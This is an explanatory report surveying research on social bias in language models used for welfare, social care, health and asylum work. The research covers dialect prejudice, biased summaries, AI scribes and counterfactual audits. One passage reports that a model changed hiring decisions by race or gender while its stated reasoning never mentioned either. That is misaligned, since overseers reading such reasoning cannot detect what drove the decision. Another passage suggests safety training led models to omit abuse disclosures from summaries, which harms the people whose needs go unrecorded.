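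More careful cleaning does not reliably solve the problem either. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, removed explicit stereotypes from a text collection, then balanced it by adding copies of sentences with the groups swapped, such as "she" for "he". Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not consistently do better on bias tests after being fine-tuned on the result. These models had already been pre-trained on other text, so the experiment does not show whether using such data for pre-training would reduce bias.

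### What post-training rewards

Post-training acts on a model's answers. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If r1 and r2 are the scores of two answers, then:

P(people prefer answer 1) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2)

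People have a 73% chance of preferring an answer that scores one point higher than another. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights so that the model writes higher-scoring answers.

Later training can greatly reduce open prejudice. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models clearly favoured the writer's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

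However, reward models can also be biased. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models and found that they sometimes scored the stereotyped answer highest, although the stereotypes varied between models. Earlier research described in *Dialect vs Demographics* found that reward models were 4% less accurate on average with African American English and often scored it lower than other text. Post-training with such a reward model could discourage slurs but also teach the language model that this dialect makes an answer worse.

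### Dialect prejudice

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for prejudice without mentioning race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated each into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". They also used unpaired tweets, since people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

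The 12 models tested included versions of GPT-2, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that the older models linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. Misspelled text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, did not produce the same associations, so a general dislike of non-standard writing can't fully explain the pattern.

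The dialect also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with Standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, and a real file would contain other facts that might outweigh the dialect or interact with it.

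OpenAI trained GPT-3 without human feedback and GPT-3.5 with it, so the researchers compared the two to see what the feedback had changed. They rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt contained only the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. But it shows that a model's descriptions of a named group can become much more positive while its response to the group's dialect barely changes.

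Tests in 2026 found the same prejudice in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yes-or-no questions about each version. Compared with the standard version, the average share of "yes" answers for African American English changed as follows:

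| Question | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −15 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

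The drop in "professional" may partly reflect a judgement about formality that many human readers would share, but that can't explain why the same message seems angrier. The 19 models included GPT-4o, which Open Rights Group says is behind the Home Office's asylum summaries. However, the texts were few and short, Törnberg added the dialect features systematically rather than collecting real speech, and the results may not apply to the English of an Eritrean asylum seeker.

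Dialect prejudice seems to get worse when a model compares people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the paired tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as laziness and politeness. The gap between dialects was larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated them separately, though other versions of Llama did not show this consistently. Pokharel and colleagues used paired comparisons to rank homeless households in St. Louis, so a test that scored each household separately might miss some of the bias in such a ranking.

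Naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap even larger, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more positive when race was explicit. These findings may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet that already contained the dialect. A model may describe a group positively in general and still rate a particular member of it lower.

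Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the prejudice by fine-tuning models to give the African American English version of each tweet the same score as the standard version. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement often didn't carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

### Associations that survive post-training

Cues other than dialect can also trigger bias. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with tests that GPT-4 passes easily. When a question gave too little information to tell which of two people had done something, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave eight post-trained models a less obvious task based on psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which a model receives a list of words and must write one of two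 names or groups beside each.

In one example, GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "boy" or "girl". It gave five of the seven sciences to "boy" and five of the seven humanities to "girl". The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no overall lean, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 scored 1 by assigning all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, including ones about disability, age and mental illness.

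A score of 1 can exaggerate the strength of an association, because the model must pick one of two options for every word and a slight preference can decide each choice. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. They had GPT-4 write profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then asked it which should apply to be a secretary and which an executive. It more often suggested the Black candidate for the secretary's job. Biases in decisions were weaker than those in word associations but still appeared for most of the stereotypes.

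Many newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes reduces the bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each:

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
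| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. For Claude, the researchers changed only the reasoning setting. Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, and almost none on the one between skin tone and pleasantness. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and reasoning did not reduce those associations. Reasoning may therefore help mainly when it leads a model to recognise a stereotype that post-training has taught it to avoid. A stereotype is less likely to be obvious in a caseworker's file than in these tests.

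### Over-correction

Post-training can also make a model favour a group that is usually disadvantaged. In a second experiment, Törnberg inserted different first names into 211 short biographies and collected about four million answers. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 and 8 percentage points respectively. But 18 of them also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. An auditor who changed only the names and asked only about hiring would conclude that the models favour Black applicants, and would miss both the lower self-discipline ratings and the 31-point penalty for dialect.

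Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that auditors most often test for. This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment didn't test the models as they were before post-training, so it can't confirm the cause. The OLMo models that over-represented women after post-training make the explanation more plausible.

Over-correction can also appear only when prompts are realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models decided whether to interview job candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the differences in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This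 produced differences of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The differences remained when the researchers deleted the employer's statements about diversity.

A supervisor would not have found the bias by reading the models' written reasoning. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

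A white or male candidate who loses an interview because a model favours a disadvantaged group has suffered direct discrimination. The same groups may not benefit in welfare decisions, because the direction of bias can depend on the task. Bai and colleagues found bias in the opposite direction when GPT-4 had to match candidates to jobs of different status.

### Editing a model's internal representations

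Instead of telling a model to ignore race, Karvonen and Marks changed the numbers that represent it inside the model. As a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then calculated the midpoint, b, between the two groups along this direction. Whenever the model produces an activation v, the edit replaces it with:

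v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction. If the average is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, the midpoint is 2, so the edit sets this value to 2 in every activation and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and token.

In four open-weight models, the edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had found the directions using separate, AI-written scenarios. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model.

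An agency can use this method only if it has access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models unless the supplier does the editing. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on hiring, for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women. They did not test whether it would remove dialect prejudice.

An employer can usually ignore a candidate's race, but an asylum claim may depend on the claimant's ethnicity or religion, and a disability benefit depends on disability. If an edit made the model worse at distinguishing these characteristics, it might treat claimants more alike by overlooking the facts that entitle them to help.

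## Bias in summaries of case records

A caseworker can also miss facts that entitle someone to help because a summary left them out. Suppose a care manager has to rank 30 older people's files by urgency, and a model cuts the 400-word description in each file to 50 words. One summary says that a woman "manages well despite her limitations" but omits the most important fact, that she has recently fallen twice, so the manager puts off her visit for a month. The omission delays the visit even though the model made no recommendation and the full record is accurate.

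Over half of England's councils use LLMs to support social workers (LSE, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, 2025), and it is unclear which models. The government wants more services to adopt the technology (Department of Health and Social Care, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*, 2026).

### An experiment with London care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models summarise the same needs differently for men and women. The records were "pen portraits" from a London council, dated from 2010 to 2020, in which social workers described older people's needs at the time of an assessment. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and excluded those that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

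Meta's Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and punctuation of each portrait and wrote a second version with the gender swapped, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" but keeping the same needs. After further checks, Rickman had 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The people described were 82.5 years old on average.

Four models summarised both versions of every portrait: Meta's BART and T5, which Google trained on C4, both from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024. Each model used six length settings, from a 50-token limit to no limit. This produced 29,616 summaries (617 portraits × 2 versions × 4 models × 6 length settings).

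Rickman first used two existing classifiers to compare the summaries' sentiment, or how positive or negative the wording sounds. A third classifier failed a preliminary check because it scored the original portraits differently when only the gender changed. Both classifiers rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1. A summary can sound positive because it mentions fewer illnesses, so these differences don't mean that Gemma favoured women. The two classifiers' scores were also barely correlated (0.09), which makes them weak evidence of what Gemma did differently.

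The second test is easier to interpret. Rickman listed words connected with four themes and counted them in the summaries. The two versions of each portrait contained these words equally often, so any large difference in the totals must come from the model that wrote the summaries.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
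| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health words and 8.1% more mental-health words for men than for women. The difference in a typical summary was small. Across 3,702 summaries for each gender, Gemma averaged 4.1 physical-health words per summary for men and 3.9 for women.

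Last, Rickman compared how often individual words appeared in the summaries for men and women. Among thousands of words, some were bound to differ by chance, so Rickman counted a word only if it passed two statistical tests. In Gemma's summaries, "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. "Disabled" appeared 19 times, 18 of them about men. No word passed both tests for Llama 3. BART and T5 showed some differences, but fewer than Gemma.

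### Inclusion bias and linguistic bias

Inclusion bias means that summaries cover different facts for different groups. In one of Rickman's pairs, Gemma wrote that a man in hospital after a fall had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". BART included a sentence in one woman's summary saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but omitted it from the man's.

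Linguistic bias means that summaries describe the same fact in different words. Gemma called a man "a disabled individual" and the matching woman "a wheelchair user". It wrote that another man was "unable to access the community", but that the matching woman could manage her daily activities "despite her mobility issues". It also tended to begin women's summaries with "The text describes" and men's with the man himself. As a result, the word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. In a 50-token summary, such an opening leaves less room for details such as a diagnosis.

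These pairs illustrate the bias but do not prove it, because the models chose tokens with some randomness and two summaries of the same portrait would also differ. The evidence for bias comes from the totals. Rickman found similar patterns with about 400 artificial case notes.

If a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, the model may have left it out for the woman or invented it for the man. Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms, which amounts to about 1.6 million checks, and found that the models had invented a term only 18 times, 11 for women and seven for men. Many of those checks were for terms that a model had no reason to mention, so the 1.6 million figure makes invention look rarer than it is. But 18 inventions across four models are far too few to explain Gemma's gap of 674 physical-health words. Omission is the better explanation, and it is harder for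 a caseworker to notice because nothing in the summary is false.

### Did the method favour Llama 3?

Llama 3 was tested on texts it had been used to prepare, a problem that Rickman does not discuss. This could have helped Llama 3. For example, the cleaned portraits may have been closer to its own style, which could make its summaries more consistent. This effect is probably small, because the cleaning changed little beyond spelling, typing errors and punctuation.

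The selection of pairs is a more serious concern. Rickman discarded a pair if the two versions had different numbers of sentences, or if any sentence differed in word count, not counting gendered words. If Llama 3 had softened a description while changing a man to a woman, the pair would often have failed this check. The check was necessary for a fair comparison, but it may have removed some of the records on which Llama 3 was most likely to show bias.

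Gemma's result is less vulnerable to this problem. Llama 3 summarised the same pairs without a significant difference, so a flaw in the pairs is unlikely to have caused the difference in Gemma's summaries. In other research that Rickman cites, Llama 3 did better than Gemma in one set of fairness tests but showed more gender bias in a study that used Wikipedia content. Repeating the experiment with a different model or a simple program doing the swapping would settle the question.

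### From the wording to the care a person receives

Rickman argues that women could receive less care if social workers rely on summaries like Gemma's, because councils allocate care according to need. The experiment measured only the wording of the summaries, not whether readers correct a slanted one. For a woman to lose care, a social worker would have to read the summary in place of the full record, judge her needs lower because of it, and keep to that judgement after meeting her. Rickman expects a visit to correct some first impressions but not all.

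The small average difference does not rule out serious harm. Most people would lose nothing if their summary had slightly fewer health words, but the harm would fall on the few whose summary omitted a fact that decided how soon someone visited them or how many hours of care they got.

*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect on decisions, although the reader of the summaries was also a model. The researchers worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarised 70 kinds of request, including applications for welfare, housing and loans, each with arguments for and against approval. The researchers varied the applicant's age, gender and background, and tested in both English and Dutch. A script then removed the words that revealed these characteristics, and the model decided from the summary alone whether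 to approve the request.

The decisions hardly differed between groups. Of 64 comparisons, only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. But the same models favoured some groups when they judged the original requests, so a model may make unfair decisions even if its summaries are fair.

This is good evidence against a large, general bias in short summaries by these models. But the requests averaged only 120 words, so there was little to omit, and many concerned matters far from social care, such as refunds and film prizes. GPT-4o also writes the Home Office's asylum summaries, but from far longer texts, so it has to leave out much more.

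### Longer accounts and newer models

Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, tested longer texts. They used 154 interviews, averaging about 3,500 words, in which Black and white Americans told their life stories. Three small models, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, summarised each interview five times and listed the person's core values.

Relative to people's own words, the summaries made white men sound more competent than other groups. The people had told different stories, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers therefore added a sentence to the prompt stating the person's race and gender. Given the same interview, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among the person's values when the prompt said he was a Black man.

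Three psychology researchers then read eight of the interviews in full and compared them with the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in 21% of Llama 3.1's summaries of Black interviewees and in none of its summaries of white interviewees, but only four of the eight people were Black. They also noticed that the models left out or played down painful events. One woman spoke at length about being sexually abused as a child, and the summaries did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid the subject. In social care, such omissions could deprive social workers of the information they most need.

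Most of the measured differences between groups were small, and the researchers accept that some of these models may be good enough for research. The models, such as Gemma and Llama 3 (7 and 8 billion weights), were small and dated from 2024. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that more recent models still have stable sex biases, which differ from model to model. That fits the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3, but the paper concerns medical reasoning. We do not yet know how evenly the largest models of 2026 treat different groups when they summarise care records.

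### Notes written from recorded conversations

Many social workers and doctors now use tools that write the record itself, known in health care as AI scribes. Speech-recognition software turns a recorded conversation into a transcript, and an LLM turns the transcript into a note. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 British local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Readers can check a biased summary against the original file, but a biased note may be the only record of the conversation.

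The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers, about AI transcription tools. Its researcher Oliver Bruff described the results in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Many social workers said the tools saved time and let them pay more attention to the person in front of them. But one tool recorded symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned, an error the social worker caught before filing the note. Another social worker called the way a tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Parker, also from the institute, points out that a mild but persistent gender bias would be harder for a social worker to spot than an outright mistake, and that councils have no detailed data comparing the bias of different tools.

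Interviews can't show how common these errors are, and estimates from audits vary widely. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote about the same 142 medical consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the notes sampled had a confirmed failure, depending on how strict the standard was. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) reports a trial on 40 recordings of real care in Austrian nursing homes. Every summary contained useful information, but also something inaccurate or irrelevant. Neither result shows whether some groups get worse notes than others.

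*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searched 66,297 sections of notes from clinics in California for 251 judgemental terms. It compared drafts by two commercial AI scribes with the versions that clinicians approved. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the approved versions. Clinicians added phrases such as "poor historian", which suggests that a patient gives an unreliable account.

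These percentages probably overstate stigma, because "control" made up about a third of matches in the drafts and is not stigmatising in a phrase like "blood pressure control". The study did not compare groups of patients, but it found that clinicians added more of the listed terms when editing (7,253) than they removed (4,014). *Beyond Time Saved*, a proposal for evaluating scribes, argues that the relevant question is whether scribes increase, reduce or shift the disparities already present in clinicians' notes.

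### Errors by accent and dialect

The clearest differences between groups arise before the LLM writes anything. Researchers measure the accuracy of speech recognition with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a woman says "I can't get up the stairs alone" and speech recognition software transcribes "can't" as "can", the word error rate is one in seven, or 14%. A missing "um" would count equally as one error, although this one reverses her meaning. Speech recognition in health care still makes mistakes with negatives, drug names and measurements, according to the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*.

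*TRIDENT* (2025) reports that Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems in 2020 and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in conversations between patients and nurses during home visits. With one Amazon system, the median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. Sex can widen the gap, and *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes research in which systems did worst with women who spoke minority dialects.

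Accents from outside the United States cause similar problems. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports average error rates as low as 12–18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but above 25% in many systems for West and North African accents. Most systems had error rates above 40% on a test of African names, and a wrong name can lead readers to attribute a statement to the wrong family member.

More suitable training data can greatly reduce speech-recognition errors. *TRIDENT* describes a test on Jamaican Patois in which the large version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 89%, compared with 30% for a smaller version fine-tuned on Patois. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compares speech-recognition models in order of release and finds that the gap between varieties of English has persisted despite general progress.

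A worse transcript does not always produce a worse note. An earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite found an average of 13.9 transcript errors per note, of which 19.5% reached the note. An LLM can often infer a misheard word from context. But the more words it has to infer, the more it may rely on what people in similar texts usually say, which could introduce stereotypes from its training data into the record. To confirm this, researchers would have to trace errors from the recording to the finished note.

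There is less evidence about the notes themselves. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the quality of summaries did not differ by patients' age, background or education, but it was lower when patients switched between languages. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that scribes also copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes in simulated appointments in English and Spanish. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most evaluations have involved English-speaking patients with straightforward problems. They therefore provide little evidence of how well scribes would summarise a refugee's description of an injury given through an interpreter.

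### Nursing-care plans

A care plan goes further than a summary or note because it proposes what staff should do. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write plans for a heart patient who becomes upset and insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They created 96 versions of the patient by varying sex, age, income, education and whether the patient lived in a town or the countryside. GPT-4 wrote 100 plans for each version, 9,600 in total, and two researchers recorded which of eight themes each plan covered.

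Plans for women were 10% less likely than plans for men to cover safety management. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to include changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for patients aged 65 or over were 62% more likely to involve the family than plans for a younger comparison group. Some of these differences could be reasonable, since an older patient may need more help from relatives, but it is harder to see why a woman in the same situation as a man should need less attention to safety.

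Experienced heart nurses then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. They scored plans for men 0.34 points higher for safety than plans for women, which is consistent with the themes. However, they scored plans for low-income patients 0.33 points higher for completeness than plans for middle-income patients, so the poorer group did not always get the worse plan. All 9,600 plans came from one model and one unusual scenario, in which the patient had just insulted a nurse. The differences might be smaller or reversed in plans for people who need help with washing and meals.

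## Bias and inconsistency in recommendations and rankings

When a caseworker accepts a model's recommendation, any bias in it affects the claimant. Researchers usually look for this bias with a counterfactual test, in which they give a model the same case several times, change only the person's identity and compare the answers.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested the company's own model, Claude 2.0, on 70 kinds of hypothetical yes-or-no decision, such as decisions about loans and housing, in which "yes" was the answer the person wanted. They varied the person's age, gender and race. In otherwise identical cases, Claude 2.0 favoured women and people from ethnic minorities over white men, and treated people over 60 less favourably than younger people. The differences became much smaller when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt, for example to tell the model that discrimination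 is illegal.

Other audits of older models found bias in different directions. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight, most of them about hiring. Models favoured disadvantaged groups in two audits, including Anthropic's, and advantaged groups in four, while the direction varied in the other two. Audits of the same model, GPT-3.5, also reached different conclusions, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

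In the Dutch experiment by Huijzer and Chen, the responses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o changed more when the prompt stated a person's gender or background than when a name only implied it. An audit that changes only names may therefore miss bias that appears when a file states someone's ethnicity.

*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) describes one of the few tests on immigration. GPT models choosing between hypothetical applicants slightly favoured women, but most nationalities had no statistically significant effect on the choices. When the researchers interviewed the models, however, GPT-4's answers suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need "additional scrutiny and security checks", and GPT-3.5's answers praised Polish applicants as a skilled workforce. A test that recorded only the choices would have missed these stereotypes, but an official could still encounter them in a model's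 written reasons.

### Health recommendations

Few hiring audits cover homelessness or poverty, but medical researchers have tested both. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment that Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They took 1,000 emergency cases, wrote 32 versions of each with different patient identities, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models.

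All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments several times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The medical facts were the same in every version of a case, so they did not justify the differences.

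Additional care does not always benefit the patient. If a homeless man comes in with a broken wrist and the model suggests a psychiatric assessment, he may wait hours for something he doesn't need, and the referral may influence the next doctor who reads his notes.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies of medical language models and found that 22 reported demographic bias. They warn that this share is probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no bias. The review also describes some null results. In one study, GPT-4's diagnoses were equally accurate across racial groups. In another, its diagnoses showed no racial bias, although it recommended urgent care more often to older patients.

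The most thorough null result came in November 2026, from *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). Human bias in this area is well documented, as American doctors treat the pain of Black and Hispanic patients less than that of white patients. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen, some with more than one setting. The models read six cases written for the study and 50 written by clinicians, rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give strong opioids. The patients came from four racial groups and both sexes. Some prompts stated race and sex, and others gave only a name.

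The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with a white man who had the same condition, and no difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When they applied the correction to each model separately, a few differences remained, and these favoured Black patients. The data were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than one point in any of the pain ratings. They were less precise about opioids, where a preliminary study of four models could have missed a gap of up to about 20 percentage points.

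The choice of model mattered far more than race or sex. One set-up gave the same white man the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%. A hospital that checked only for equal treatment could approve either model.

Young and Matthews also point out a flaw in many audits, which is that models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. They cite a test by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which this happened in between 2.5% and 23.7% of repeated pairs, depending on the model. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions in five commercial models. The lower end of that range may reflect only this random variation, but the upper end is harder to attribute to it.

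One of the other triage audits they describe may matter most for people who depend on public services. It compared the models' priorities with what later happened to the patients. Mentioning homelessness, a psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance status did not. This would fit Törnberg's suggestion that developers have mainly corrected the biases that auditors test for.

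In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two 10-year-olds had a higher risk of obesity, and told them that all other conditions were equal. The models were most consistent about poverty, naming the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. When the children differed only in where they lived, Western models tended to name the rural child and Chinese models the urban one.

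Low income is associated with childhood obesity, so these answers partly reflect accurate statistics, but the question was about individual children. A check on tone would not have caught the pattern, because every model passed the researchers' test for stigmatising language when asked about a child whose background was not mentioned.

Results for a single model can vary with the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that the Chinese model Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication. Young and Matthews also tested Qwen models and found no such gap between the sexes. Finding no bias in one task is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased in another, especially since *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) found some bias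 in every model it tested when it searched for realistic questions likely to provoke it.

### Requests for money

Lukk's experiment is closer to welfare work. Lukk gave 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education costs to 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The appeals were based on patterns in 1.3 million real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each includes a name that suggests the person's race and gender, and most explain how the person came to need money.

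The models rated some appeals one at a time, from 1 to 5, and ranked others side by side. The table shows how each group fared compared with white applicants. A minus sign means a lower priority.

| Applicants | Rating one at a time (points) | Ranking side by side (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.04 (could be chance) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.07 |

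The same models favoured Asian applicants in one format and disadvantaged them in the other, which could explain some of the disagreement between earlier audits. All the differences are small, though, and would rarely change a decision unless two applicants were almost level.

In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among several applicants. When the appeals were identical apart from the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. When the appeals also described different situations, as real ones would, equal splits became rare. The average gap between white applicants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

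Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. The dollar figures support this less strongly than they appear to, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. Once a model stops splitting the money equally for any reason, chance alone will create gaps between groups, and gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out in this average.

The reason for needing help mattered much more than race or gender. In one set of appeals for rent, the applicant had been laid off, had quit to look for better work, or had lost a job after missing shifts because of drinking. Across all the appeals, applicants whose need had an outside cause received $469 more on average than those who had made a risky choice. Applicants who had made a risky choice received $691 more than those with a stigmatised problem such as alcoholism. Applicants with a stigmatised problem received $795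 more if they said they were dealing with it, for example through treatment.

These preferences match survey results from Western countries, where people tend to think claimants deserve less if they caused their own hardship. The models could have learned this from their training text, although Lukk did not trace it there. Some of the most capable models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the pattern most closely, so more capable models will not necessarily be more neutral.

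Some benefit rules take blame into account, but a model could do so even where the rules don't. A claimant who discloses a drinking problem could then lose out to one who omits it, and an audit by race and gender would not detect this.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the applicants' names. None of the 36 group comparisons they had planned before collecting the data was significant after correction. In hiring, the models still rated Black applicants slightly higher, but the advantage was about half the size of Lukk's and could be due to chance.

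An applicant's place in the list mattered at least as much as race. The first of four listed candidates gained 0.11 positions on average, about twice the largest difference between racial groups, although the data aren't sufficient to establish that the effect of list order is larger. An agency could deal with this by shuffling the order and running the comparison several times.

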